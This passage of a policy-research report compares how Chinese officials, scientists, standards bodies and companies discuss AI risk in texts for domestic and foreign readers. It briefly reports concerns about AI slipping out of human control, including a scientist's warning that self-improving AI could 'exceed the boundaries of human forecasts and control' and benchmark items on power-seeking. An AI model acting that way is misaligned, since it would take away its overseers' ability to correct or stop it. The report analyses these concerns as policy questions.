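Still, Concordia takes part in the field it describes. It holds its own safety forum at WAIC in Shanghai, where it also launched a new version of its platform for monitoring frontier AI risks in July 2026. It benefits if foreigners think Chinese AI safety is worth their attention, which could make its overall judgements somewhat too favourable. As a Beijing organisation, it presumably also has less freedom than a Washington one to write about the armed forces or disputes among leaders. Neither pressure gives it a reason to invent a low ranking for loss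 of control.

### Three Carnegie papers

At least one director of the Carnegie Endowment's China AI Initiative, Scott Singer, favours engagement. He wrote for Carnegie in May 2026 that there would never be a good time for US–China diplomacy on AI, but that 2026 was a much better time than 2024. Three of the initiative's earlier papers use rather different evidence.

In the first, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (August 2024), Sheehan argues that concern had spread from elite scientists into top policy circles. He discusses eight official texts in some detail. Six are for domestic audiences: a science ministry committee's ethical norms from 2021, two regulations on online content, the Party's July 2024 plenum decision, an official explainer of that decision, and an article in *People's Daily*. The two for foreign audiences are the Global AI Governance Initiative and the Bletchley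 Declaration. Sheehan doesn't treat China's signing of the Bletchley Declaration as proof of concern, because China also had a clear interest in keeping its place in international discussions of AI.

Sheehan is also careful with *anquan*, writing "safety/security" wherever the Chinese is ambiguous. But one of his better domestic sources, the *People's Daily* article, has less authority than it seems to. It mentions frontier safety more explicitly than the plenum decision or its explainer, and Sheehan introduces the newspaper as the official organ of the Central Committee. Carnegie's 2025 paper on China's AI safety institute identifies the article's author as a senior official in Jiangsu province. An opinion article by a provincial official shows that the subject was acceptable in the Party's main newspaper, but it is weak evidence of what the Central Committee meant.

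Sheehan's evidence about scientists is more international. It includes a 2023 paper with foreign AI pioneers, two joint statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists), a report commissioned by the British government, and a company's pledge at a summit in Seoul. Andrew Yao, the Tsinghua computer scientist, took part in four of these five, so they are far from independent of one another. Sheehan also quotes a 2021 paper about an "intelligence explosion" co-written by Gao Wen, a prominent laboratory director. This appears to be the same paper that Wasil and Durgin quoted and Logogram found confused. By July 2024 Gao was describing artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility. His view matters because he was then the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI.

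The second paper, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), examines CnAISDA using dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese media articles and Party documents. The main text quotes no interviewee, so readers can't always tell which claims come from interviews. The account of late 2024, when several groups seemed to be bidding to become the national institute, probably relies heavily on the interviews.

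The paper's profiles of four leading figures have 21 notes, a small sample. Four notes lead to texts for Chinese readers and two to WAIC material for both audiences. Five lead to Chinese web pages, articles or speeches for foreigners, four to joint work with foreign scientists, and six to foreign organisations or media. That balance isn't surprising in profiles of people who are prominent abroad, but it means the evidence that these four are sincerely worried comes largely from what they said to foreigners or jointly with them.

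The third paper, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), is closer to a study of a single document, version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 published in September 2025. The paper also uses a Chinese-language explainer by Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology. The framework came with an official English translation, which makes it a text for both domestic and foreign readers. According to the framework, version 1.0 was meant to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

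Sheehan and Singer nevertheless think version 2.0 was written mainly for Chinese readers. TC260 released it during China's annual cybersecurity week, not at the UN General Assembly a week later, where China presented a different and vaguer initiative. Version 1.0 had also led to a draft plan for technical standards within four months, and ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. This is good evidence of a domestic audience, since an agency rarely recruits people to implement a document meant only for publicity. It is weaker evidence of action on catastrophic risk, because the standards that Sheehan and Singer report as finished and in force concern the labelling of AI-generated content.

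| Claim | Carnegie paper | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Party leaders began to treat AI safety as a matter of public safety | August 2024 | Party decision, domestic-facing |
| China may have signed at Bletchley partly to keep its seat | August 2024 | Author's inference from China's interests |
| Rival groups wanted to become the national institute | June 2025 | Public traces, rumours and probably interviews |
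| CnAISDA has government support | June 2025 | Statements by its own leaders |
| Beijing supports it mainly in order to take part abroad | June 2025 | Authors' inference from its structure |
| Policy experts now consider loss of control and weapons misuse | October 2025 | TC260 framework, dual-audience, and a Chinese explainer |

### An institute built to face outward

CnAISDA made its public debut at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. Two Chinese institutes hosted the event, one of them at Tsinghua University, where CnAISDA also has its listed address and telephone number. Singer and colleagues describe it as a network made up of existing universities, government-backed research centres and research groups under the industry ministry. Britain and the United States had set up new government bodies to test AI models. CnAISDA had no visible testing role of its own,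 though several of its members already evaluated models. It mainly represented China in conversations with other countries' institutes, outside the UN system that Beijing usually prefers.

Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA, while Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website appeared to exist only in English. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, announced CnAISDA in Paris and in an English-language article in the *South China Morning Post*. She said it had been "established with government support", but Singer and colleagues could not determine which part of the government had provided that support.

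The English name puts "safety" before "development", and the Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suggest this may reflect an effort to stress safety abroad while keeping development first at home.

They also reproduce part of a document from the launch in both languages, and the two versions differ in a similar way. The English text refers to countries' willingness to cooperate on "AI safety and governance", where the Chinese has 发展和安全治理, "development and safety governance". The English also proposes "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese proposes only early warning (预警), which doesn't require anyone to define a threshold. Both versions name the catastrophic and existential risks (灾难性或生存性风险). These are small changes of emphasis, much like those Lim and Dukalskis found in Xinhua's articles. CnAISDA shared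 the document in Paris, so the existence of a Chinese version doesn't show that officials in Beijing were meant to act on it.

Singer and colleagues conclude that the experts in CnAISDA appear genuinely worried, and that the government's support probably comes mostly from a wish to take part in global discussions. This combination is plausible and fits the evidence well.

Their further suggestion, that the group may be influencing China's top leaders, has weaker support. They rely on the April 2025 study session, whose readout called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response for AI. But the Party had already mentioned monitoring and early warning for biosafety in the 2024 plenum decision, months before CnAISDA existed. The leaders may simply have extended their usual emergency-management vocabulary to AI.

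Carnegie proposed the July 2025 WAIC as an early test of CnAISDA's domestic influence, based on how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. The results were mixed. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference, CnAISDA hosted the first WAIC plenary on AI safety, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction. Premier Li Qiang gave the conference's opening remarks, and the conference issued an action plan with detailed safety proposals, but Concordia found it unclear how anyone would carry them out. CnAISDA gained a platform in China, though the event also had a large foreign audience.

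CnAISDA was apparently still short of money that autumn, when AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described it as an "all-star team" with limited resources. The article lists Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Wei Kai of CAICT among CnAISDA's leaders. Both institutions test models, and the Shanghai laboratory has used the British institute's evaluation software. CnAISDA's members can therefore do technical work that CnAISDA doesn't do in its own name.

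CnAISDA put "safety" first in its English name, but its foreign counterparts moved away from the word. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* notes that the American institute had dropped it from its title by June 2025 and that the international network of institutes had done the same by December. Beijing was also creating other channels. Geopolitechs, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, expected a new China-backed international AI organisation to represent the country and its allies internationally. In September 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reported that the White House had announced a dialogue and an incident channel between the American and Chinese governments. CnAISDA can still bring scientists together, but foreign governments now have more direct ways to learn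 Beijing's position.

### How typical are the domestic sources?

The charge that engagement-oriented reports rely on texts written for foreign audiences applies to MIRI's memo but not to Carnegie's or Concordia AI's reports. Carnegie does rely on such texts when it discusses CnAISDA, but that institution exists largely to make statements to foreign audiences.

Using domestic sources does not guarantee a correct interpretation. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) criticises Singer for seeing "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading American and Chinese developers. It argues that the Party's political goals constrain companies and scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. This objection concerns what Chinese institutions mean by *anquan*, and more Chinese documents wouldn't answer it.

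Both organisations draw repeatedly on domestic documents from TC260, CAICT, Tsinghua and government advisory committees, and much less on party newspapers. None of the three Carnegie papers discusses a text from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), although Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* names the PLA and the ministries of state security and public security among the Chinese bodies involved. Concordia covers the security agencies somewhat better, including the State Security ministry's guidance and a new TC260 group that brings police and security bodies together under the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

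It makes sense to prefer technical bodies because loss of control is a technical subject, and a standards committee is more likely than a newspaper editor to write about it in usable detail. TC260 also matters more than its formal rank suggests. Geopolitechs explains that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator, has been in no hurry to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI, and keeps its influence through TC260's yearly framework updates. TC260 is probably the best public source for predicting what companies will have to test next year.

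Framework 2.0 is a poor source for judging how much the whole leadership worries about catastrophe, because a committee whose job is to list AI risks will list many. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty in the document. They point out that control of politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules so far. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, cites a study that found political requirements increasingly built into the technical standards for generative AI as well. Quoting only the passages on loss of control would give a false impression even of TC260.

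Experts are probably over-represented too. Sheehan argues that senior academics in China have more say in policy than their American peers because they fill the government's advisory bodies, but Geopolitechs says many academic debates on AI governance seem to have had little influence on policy. Both could be right if officials consult scientists on how to regulate but not on whether growth should come first. Many of the warnings also come from one circle around Yao and his Tsinghua colleague Xue Lan.

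The warnings that reach the Chinese public are often about more ordinary risks. In March 2026 the national cybersecurity emergency team warned about flaws in OpenClaw, an AI agent program, and the Ministry of State Security followed with a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" (安全养殖手册). The dangers were hijacked software and misinformation. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, the manual's title drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, and *People's Daily* covered the emergency team's warning. A survey of the popular press that month would have found plenty of material on AI *anquan*, nearly all of it unrelated to extinction.

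Timing can also distort the sample. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe a cycle in which Beijing shifts between control and growth depending on how it sees its technology and economy. Sheehan's first paper came out five months before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. After that release, leaders pushed AI even harder as a source of growth. By October 2025, Sheehan and Singer thought China was giving more weight to development than to risk in both rhetoric and practice.

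Foreign-facing statements can also sound less worried about AI risk than domestic texts. In September 2026, when American AI executives called for slower development, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to Lee. Someone who read only that response, and not TC260's warning about human control from the same month, would have underestimated how seriously at least one part of the Chinese state took the risk.

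## Diplomatic speeches and Communist Party documents, 2023 to 2025

Each year from 2023 to 2025, Chinese leaders or senior diplomats addressed AI risk in texts for foreigners, and the Party leadership did so in texts for Chinese officials. Both groups speak for the state, so comparing their texts avoids the main problem with expert opinion, which is that experts may not. The important points to compare in each pair are which dangers the speakers named and in what order, whom they blamed, and what they wanted done.

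### 2023: political security and a wild horse

On May 30, 2023, Xi Jinping chaired a Party meeting on national security. The Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023) quotes Xinhua's account of the meeting. Participants discussed the need to "safeguard political security" and to improve the "security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence". Political security, the Party's term for the safety of its own rule, came first, followed by internet data and then AI. In the quoted passages, nobody is blamed for the risks of AI, and the only remedy is better governance, with no detail about what that would involve.

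The account also speaks of being ready for "worst-case and extreme scenarios" and even "dangerous storms". These phrases refer to China's national security in general, though the headline about AI makes them easy to misread as a warning of machine catastrophe. The *Beijing Youth Daily* addressed AI more directly, reporting that officials should assess the potential risks and keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. Sheehan points out that senior leaders had used that phrase for years, in contexts suggesting that they meant national security and sovereign control over AI more than technical safety.

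By coincidence, hundreds of scientists and executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, signed a public statement the same day that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Associated Press covered both events in one article. The Xinhua passages it quotes do not mention extinction or machines that escape control.

Seven weeks later, on July 18, the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI, and Ambassador Zhang Jun spoke for China. The English record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), shows that he started with AI's benefits to research, health care and transport. He then listed concerns about data privacy, false information, social inequality and lost jobs, and singled out misuse by terrorists or extremists as a significant threat to international peace. After that he set out five principles, and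 foreign compilers often quote the warnings in the first two. Under "ethics first", he wanted to keep AI "from running away from us like a wild horse". Under "safety and controllability", he asked for assurance that risks beyond human control would not occur, that machines would not kill autonomously, and that people could halt AI at critical moments.

Zhang's wording differs slightly between the Chinese and English records. In the Chinese record, the UN Security Council's *维护国际和平与安全* (2023), the device for halting AI is a 停止键 ("stop button"), but the English record has "pause button". Zhang also opposed "小院高墙" ("small yard, high fence"), the phrase American officials use for strict export controls on a few key technologies. The English record has only "exclusive clubs", so an English reader could miss which policy he meant. UN staff produce these records, so the differences are not evidence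 that Beijing was tailoring its message, but quoting the English slightly understates both Zhang's warning and his complaint about the United States.

Zhang spent a good part of the speech on this complaint. Under the third principle, fairness, he accused "certain developed countries" of seeking technological hegemony and maliciously obstructing the technological development of others. The fourth, openness, is largely about the same grievance. He asked for systems for risk warning and response, testing throughout an AI system's life, clear responsibility for leading technology companies, and a central role for the UN. But he also wanted each country to remain free to govern AI according to its "national conditions", and he did not commit China to anything it was not already doing.

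Zhang did not mention human extinction either. Zeng Yi had just told the meeting that AI could cause it in the short or long term, because nobody had found a way to stop AI exploiting human weaknesses. Zhang thanked Zeng for his insights without taking up the point. Mozambique's representative went further than Zhang, arguing that states should negotiate a treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged. Zhang therefore did not sound especially alarmed by the standards of the meeting, although foreigners often cite his speech as a sign of Chinese alarm.

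Two more texts for foreign audiences followed that autumn. In October Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles that includes a call to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Sheehan traces this language to ethical norms that a science ministry committee issued in 2021 for use in China. A few weeks later Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and former AI researcher, represented China at Britain's AI Safety Summit, where China signed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration focuses on the dangers of the most advanced systems and places no new requirements on its signatories. Because it is a joint statement with 28 other parties, its wording is weaker evidence of Chinese priorities than Zhang's speech or Xi's initiative.

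China's leadership warned its own officials about AI risk in May, before its diplomats spoke about it in July, October and November. Even the principle of human control appeared at home first, though in a document with much less authority. This order counts against the idea that China's leaders took up AI risk only to impress foreigners. If they had, the diplomatic warnings would probably have come first and the Party press would have echoed them.

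At the May meeting, the leadership was apparently worried about threats to political stability and information security, whereas the diplomats warned of machines that people cannot stop. The meeting is therefore good evidence that leaders saw AI as a security problem, but not that they feared losing control of it.

### 2024: one clause in a list of dangers

On July 4, 2024, China issued the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), which a premier attended for the first time that year. The declaration, written for delegates from many countries, discusses development before safety. Its safety section stresses data security and privacy and calls for international cooperation to keep terrorists and organised criminals from using AI.

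Later that month the Central Committee held its third plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years. One clause of its decision reads 建立人工智能安全监管制度. The official English version is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", and Sheehan translates it more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) reported that the plenum had called for "monitoring" AI safety, but the Chinese wording is stronger. 监管 (*jianguan*) covers regulating as well as supervising, and 建立 ("establish") implies that the necessary system did not yet exist. The clause is also vaguer than the official English, because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". The Party's translators chose "safety", while Zhang and Li's 2025 article on the same clause, published in a Beijing university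 journal, has the English title *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*.

The clause's position in the document helps narrow its meaning. Sheehan found it in a long section on national security, in a subsection on "public security governance" that deals with emergencies and disaster relief. The subsection covers food and drug safety, biosafety, the need for a stronger cybersecurity system, and AI, in that order. The document deals with AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan concludes that the leaders meant large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics, not political content. Sheehan seems right to rule out political content, but because the clause comes right after cybersecurity, it is unclear whether the leaders were thinking of AI that causes disasters or AI that hackers can attack.

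The decision also calls for promoting AI. According to China Brief's *Survey* (2024), which reproduces the Chinese clause, it lists AI as one of eight technologies that the leadership considers critical to modernising China. The decision presents AI as an industry to build in some places and as a hazard to regulate in others, without discussing what to do if the two aims conflict.

**What officials were told the clause meant**

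After a plenum, the Party publishes explanations so that officials know how to apply the decision. These explanations show how leaders wanted officials to understand a clause of only a few words, though they are not entirely consistent with one another.

An official explainer that accompanied the decision mentioned AI's risks to jobs, privacy and the "norms of international relations", Sheehan reports, but did not explicitly refer to the dangers of frontier systems that concern Western AI safety researchers. The Economist quotes a study guide for Party cadres with a much more worried tone. The guide says China should abandon "uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety" and that AI must always be controllable because it will determine "the fate of all mankind". It also calls for regulators to act before harm occurs. The Economist adds that Xi is said to have edited the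 guide personally. If true, this would make it unusually good evidence of his thinking. The magazine doesn't give the guide's title.

The sentence about growth is not specific to AI, since Party leaders have long told officials to balance growth against security in every part of the economy. The phrase about the fate of mankind is harder to dismiss as boilerplate, because officials could justify protecting data or controlling chatbots without it.

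Another guide shows how differently the Party discusses technology when it writes for domestic readers. Two Party publishers, one under the Propaganda Department and the other under the Organization Department, compiled *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*. One answer lists AI among the new technologies driving industrial change. Another explains why China needs secure supply chains and accuses "the United States and other Western countries" of escalating their "containment and suppression" of China and forcibly cutting links with it. At the UN, Zhang Jun had blamed only "certain developed countries" for much the same thing. The guide's main remedy is to make China's supplies of chips, basic software and other products more independent and controllable. The passage uses the same words for "security" (安全) and "controllable" (可控) as Zhang's second principle, but applies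 them to supply chains rather than to stopping a runaway machine.

**A signal, or a routine list?**

The Economist thought the plenum clause showed that Xi took fears of catastrophe seriously, and placed it in a dispute between scientists worried about AI and officials who wanted faster progress. Andrew Yao, one of the scientists, said that month that AI posed a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons. Yin Hejun, the science minister, had revived an old Party slogan that development is the greatest source of security, and most of the security establishment reportedly considered falling behind America the bigger risk. On this reading, the worried scientists won a victory when AI safety appeared in the Party's most important policy document of the year.

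A sceptic would answer that the Party routinely lists dangers. Its long documents contain many items that commit nobody to anything, and some are there mainly so officials can later show they thought of the problem. The drafters may have put AI beside biohazards and natural disasters only to update the list. The guide's remark about growth would also fit this view.

Other parts of the state took up the plenum's clause on AI safety to some extent, which is better evidence that it mattered than its presence on a list. Concordia AI reports that the revised National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, which replaced a version from 2005, included AI safety among the risks that officials must monitor, alongside animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days later the Politburo held a study session on building a "safer China", which again placed AI under public security.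 In December 2024 an official at a research centre with close ties to the national security authorities had written that AI safety would be a "key area of work for the next five years" because the plenum had included it.

This makes it hard to argue that the clause was empty. But the follow-up suggests that the state was adding AI to its system for handling emergencies, which is a narrower reading than The Economist's suggestion that the plenum might lead to new restrictions on AI research. A national AI law had dropped off the government's agenda in 2024, and in March 2025 the legislature's standing committee promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI. The government's main report to the same legislative session discussed large models and robots but not AI safety.

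The security analyst's essay suggests what the clause could mean to people close to the security services. The risks it covered were hackers' attacks on AI models, deepfakes, social disruption, misuse in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and China developing AI more slowly than other countries. It did not explicitly discuss loss of control. Zhang and Li, who work at an economics institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, also gave the clause an economic purpose. They called an AI regulatory system necessary for dealing with risk and a first step toward removing institutional obstacles and releasing new sources of growth.

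### 2025: the space for risk, development and self-reliance

Ding Xuexiang's speech at Davos on January 21, 2025 is probably the period's most vivid warning to a foreign audience. Ding is one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee and runs the Party's science and technology commission, so he has authority over AI policy at home. He called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino", a danger that is obvious and likely but neglected, and promised that China would not compete recklessly. He also compared AI to a car on a highway, whose driver needs reliable brakes to accelerate with confidence.

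Concordia AI thinks the wording matters because top Chinese officials rarely call a specific risk a gray rhino, and their earlier uses of the term in finance coincided with government action. That is a fair reason to take the speech more seriously than most. But Ding applied the label to competition between countries, not to AI itself, and his car metaphor presented brakes as a way to drive faster. Other governments were at least partly responsible for the competition he warned about, and China also wants his proposed remedy, cooperation under the UN, for other reasons.

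Three months later the Politburo held its study session on AI, and Xi's language about risk was at least as strong as Ding's. According to ChinaTalk, he called the risks "unprecedented" and suggested systems for "technology monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response". ChinaTalk considers this more forward-looking than his remarks at the 2018 session on AI, and possibly than any earlier statement on AI safety directly from him. His proposal is also more specific than the plenum clause, because it names functions that some agency would have to perform.

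Most of the session, however, was about other subjects. Xi called for new strategic industries and an AI-led change in scientific research. According to Xinhua's readout, he also called for self-reliance and for AI hardware and software that are "independent and controllable" (自主可控). A specialist in DigiChina's forum on the session read the session as a sign that China expects to win its competition with the United States by using AI widely, not by racing to artificial general intelligence. If so, China's leaders may have had less reason than their American counterparts to think about superintelligence, whatever they thought of the risks.

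The table compares the session with the year's other main texts.

| Text | Audience | Risk | Development | Self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Davos, January | Foreign | Unchecked competition between countries | AI's benefits for all countries | None |
| Politburo session, April | Chinese | "Unprecedented" risks; monitoring, warning and emergency response | New industries, AI in science, wide use | A main theme |
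| Li Qiang at WAIC, July | Both | A sentence on risks and one on human control | First two of three proposals | None |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July | Mainly foreign | Tenth of 13 points | First seven points | None |
| Five-Year Plan proposals, October | Chinese | Better AI laws and ethical rules | AI throughout the economy | A main theme |

The texts differ most clearly in the last column, on self-reliance. It is a main theme of both domestic texts, but the texts for foreigners leave it out and discuss openness and sharing instead. At WAIC in July, Premier Li Qiang offered to work with other countries on technological breakthroughs and to do more open-source work, according to the official summary that Geopolitechs (2025) translated. Brookings found the same split in its study of network technology, years before AI safety became a diplomatic subject. The two messages are compatible,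 since a country can share its finished models while trying not to depend on foreign chips. But a foreign official who read only Li's speech would get a poor idea of what Beijing was spending money on.

The column on risk shows that in 2025 neither Li's speech nor the Action Plan expressed more concern than the domestic texts. They should have if Chinese leaders were exaggerating their worries for foreign audiences. According to the summary of his speech, Li said that AI's risks "have drawn widespread attention" and that people should control the technology, then turned to access, innovation and governance. In April, Xi had spoken more bluntly about the risks when he addressed the Politburo.

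The summary may understate what Li said. Concordia AI staff who were in the hall report that his full remarks, which the government did not publish, went deeper into some of these topics. The foreign guests therefore heard more than was later available to readers in China or abroad.

The conference released the Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day, three days after the White House published its own AI plan. The introduction refers to "unprecedented opportunities" and "unparalleled risks and challenges". Xi had used similar wording in April, which suggests that it had become a fixed phrase. The first seven points cover innovation, industry, infrastructure, data and energy. The tenth, on safety, is fairly concrete. It calls for risk assessments, testing systems, sharing information about threats, emergency response, and research on making AI systems easier to interpret. Other points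 add safety standards for open-source software and mutual recognition of testing platforms. None of the 13 points mentions loss of control or weapons of mass destruction.

The plan accuses no country by name, though it asks all countries to remove technological barriers. It does not require any Chinese ministry to act, and its official status is unclear. Concordia AI stresses that it was issued in the conference's name, not directly by the central government, and that no agency is responsible for carrying it out. However, a report for the World Internet Conference later that year listed it as one of China's own policy documents and cited the foreign ministry's website.

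In October 2025 the Central Committee approved its proposals for the 2026–2030 Five-Year Plan. They call for AI across industry, science and public services, and for better laws, rules and ethical guidelines to govern it. Pei (2025), in *Same Strategy, But Different Emphasis*, sees the proposals as a continuation of the "security-centered development strategy" that the Party unveiled in 2020, now with a gloomier view of the outside world and more investment to reduce China's strategic vulnerabilities. Security here means withstanding foreign pressure. The final plan of March 2026 sets out where to build data centres and calls for more public cloud services, according to DigiChina's forum on the plan.

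The Five-Year Plan covers risk only briefly, but this doesn't prove indifference, since it is mainly an economic document and few governments discuss catastrophes at length in their economic plans. The emergency plan of February 2025, which includes AI, is a better place to look for concern about risk. Still, the Five-Year Plan influences funding and officials' careers, while the emergency plan mostly lists what officials should watch for. Officials who had to choose between the two would have little doubt that their superiors cared more about the Five-Year Plan.

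**The professor who briefed the Politburo**

Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture at the April session. It remains unpublished, but his speech at WAIC three months later gives some idea of his views. He argued that AI was showing a capacity for self-improvement, and that once it controlled its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also warned that rushing to deploy AI might bring companies or countries a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight.

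Concordia AI notes that Zheng had not previously spoken in public about the safety of frontier AI. It is suggestive that someone who now worries about loss of control addressed the Politburo for part of a day, but this doesn't show that he raised the subject there. Only one slide of his WAIC talk dealt with safety and governance, and he may have adjusted the talk to suit an audience that included Geoffrey Hinton and other foreign scientists known for their warnings about AI. Even if he did tell the Politburo about self-improving AI, the published summary does not mention it.

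### The World Internet Conference, November 2025

The CAC, the lead AI regulator, organises the World Internet Conference. In November 2025 one of the conference's expert committees released a report in Chinese and English on a global system for AI safety. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the report, and about 40 experts contributed, including people from Alibaba, Tencent, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the website of *People's Daily*. The drafting team came entirely from Chinese institutions, so the report cannot be attributed to its foreign contributors.

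Zeng, Wang and colleagues warn of major risks to global strategic security, critical infrastructure and human survival. Both the Chinese and English texts mention human survival (人类生存), so the experts did not reserve this warning for foreign readers. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, they propose that states jointly restrict AI in areas such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, share early-warning tools, and agree on emergency procedures that could include suspending dangerous experiments and halting a model's deployment. These proposals are much closer to what AI safety researchers abroad want than anything in the Action Plan four months earlier.

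In the report's opening chapter, Zeng and colleagues complain, like the diplomats, that some countries use export controls and technology blockades to gain a strategic advantage, which they think leaves less room for cooperation. They name no country there, but their footnotes cite American studies of American export rules. Their statistics are also mostly about ordinary harm. They report that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, with over 60% involving matters such as reliability, digital security, privacy and accountability. Those figures can't show whether the risk to human survival is growing.

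The official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions, by contrast, barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety, according to Concordia AI. It infers that experts, and not yet the top political leadership, were driving discussion of extreme risks at the conference, though it thinks the report could influence the regulator that organises the event.

The writers of the summaries may have omitted the warning partly because the summaries were short and general and left out most technical subjects. But the same thing happened in New York in 2023, when Zeng spoke of extinction and the ambassador who followed him did not. On both occasions the Chinese state gave a scientist an official platform for the warning and kept it out of its own statement. This lets officials benefit from appearing open to the concern without adopting it. It could also be how a cautious bureaucracy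 tests an idea before its leaders commit to it, and DigiChina's forum dates Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI to July 2026, eight months after the conference.

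## Safety frameworks, company pledges and content rules in Chinese and English

Speeches and Party documents rarely specify what engineers should test. Chinese AI companies work with standards, technical frameworks and the pledges they have signed, and several of these exist in both Chinese and English. A foreigner and a Chinese official can easily interpret the same document differently, mostly because the word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security".

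### A pledge and a question bank

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed an AI safety pledge (人工智能安全承诺) and published it in Chinese and English. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Zhipu AI and a subsidiary of ByteDance. The English version translates the single word *anquan* as "safety and security". The signatories proposed a system for testing models during development, partly through red-teaming, in which developers question a model to check whether its answers are safe.

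Carnegie's Scott Singer saw the pledge as evidence of "strong similarity" between Chinese and foreign thinking on safeguards against catastrophic risk. Alex Colville of the China Media Project replied that *anquan* means something else within China, and cited a standard for generative AI that the CAC, the lead AI regulator, released a few months after the pledge. The standard took effect on November 1, 2025.

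The standard lists 31 "main safety and security risks" that developers must guard against. Violations of "core socialist values" come first, including undermining national unity and endangering national security. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every type of content the service generates in every language it supports, and must update it at least once a month. One of the main bodies behind the standard also helped write a separate set of sample questions. These test whether a model treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power, Taiwan's democratisation as undermining national unity, and public artwork as a possible form of extremism.

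Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the standard, as did two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. Colville concludes that the standard is probably a fair guide to what the companies meant in their pledge, with political security first. Colville also asked some chatbots in English for exchange programmes that preserve Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and gave a stock answer about the government's work for all ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended a few, along with some that the government sponsors.

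### Does the standard refute Singer?

The China Media Project has strong evidence of censorship, but this is weaker evidence of what the pledge means. Companies must file a model with the CAC and meet its content rules before they can legally launch it in China, so helping to write those rules reveals little about what a company means by "safety" in the pledge. An airline can help draft rules for screening passengers and still worry about engine failure, and in Chinese both are matters of *anquan*. The chatbot answers show that the content controls work even in English, but they don't show whether Zhipu also tests its models for deception.

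Three months before the companies signed, TC260, the national standards committee, published an AI *anquan* framework that also used the wider meaning, covering bioweapons and uncontrollable AI as well as more ordinary faults.

On priorities, though, a Chinese source supports Colville. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, plays a central role in companies' safety commitments, and in November 2025 it compared Chinese safety tests with foreign ones. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT found overlapping methods, but that foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

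CAICT's own benchmark also narrowed. In April 2024 it covered topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". According to ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, the May 2025 update gave results only for hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

Both meanings therefore exist in China, but the regulator enforces only one of them. A company can't launch a chatbot that fails the content tests, but if it never tests for loss of control, it has at most broken a promise. Singer's "consensus" plausibly describes what companies and scientists say they care about, but it is too strong a word for what companies do.

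Chinese companies' safety practices may be changing. In autumn 2026 Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that the company formerly called Zhipu AI had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. But when Concordia monitored frontier models in the first quarter of that year, it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Neither the new department nor the staged release is evidence that the pledge had any effect.

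### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, in both languages, during China's cybersecurity week.

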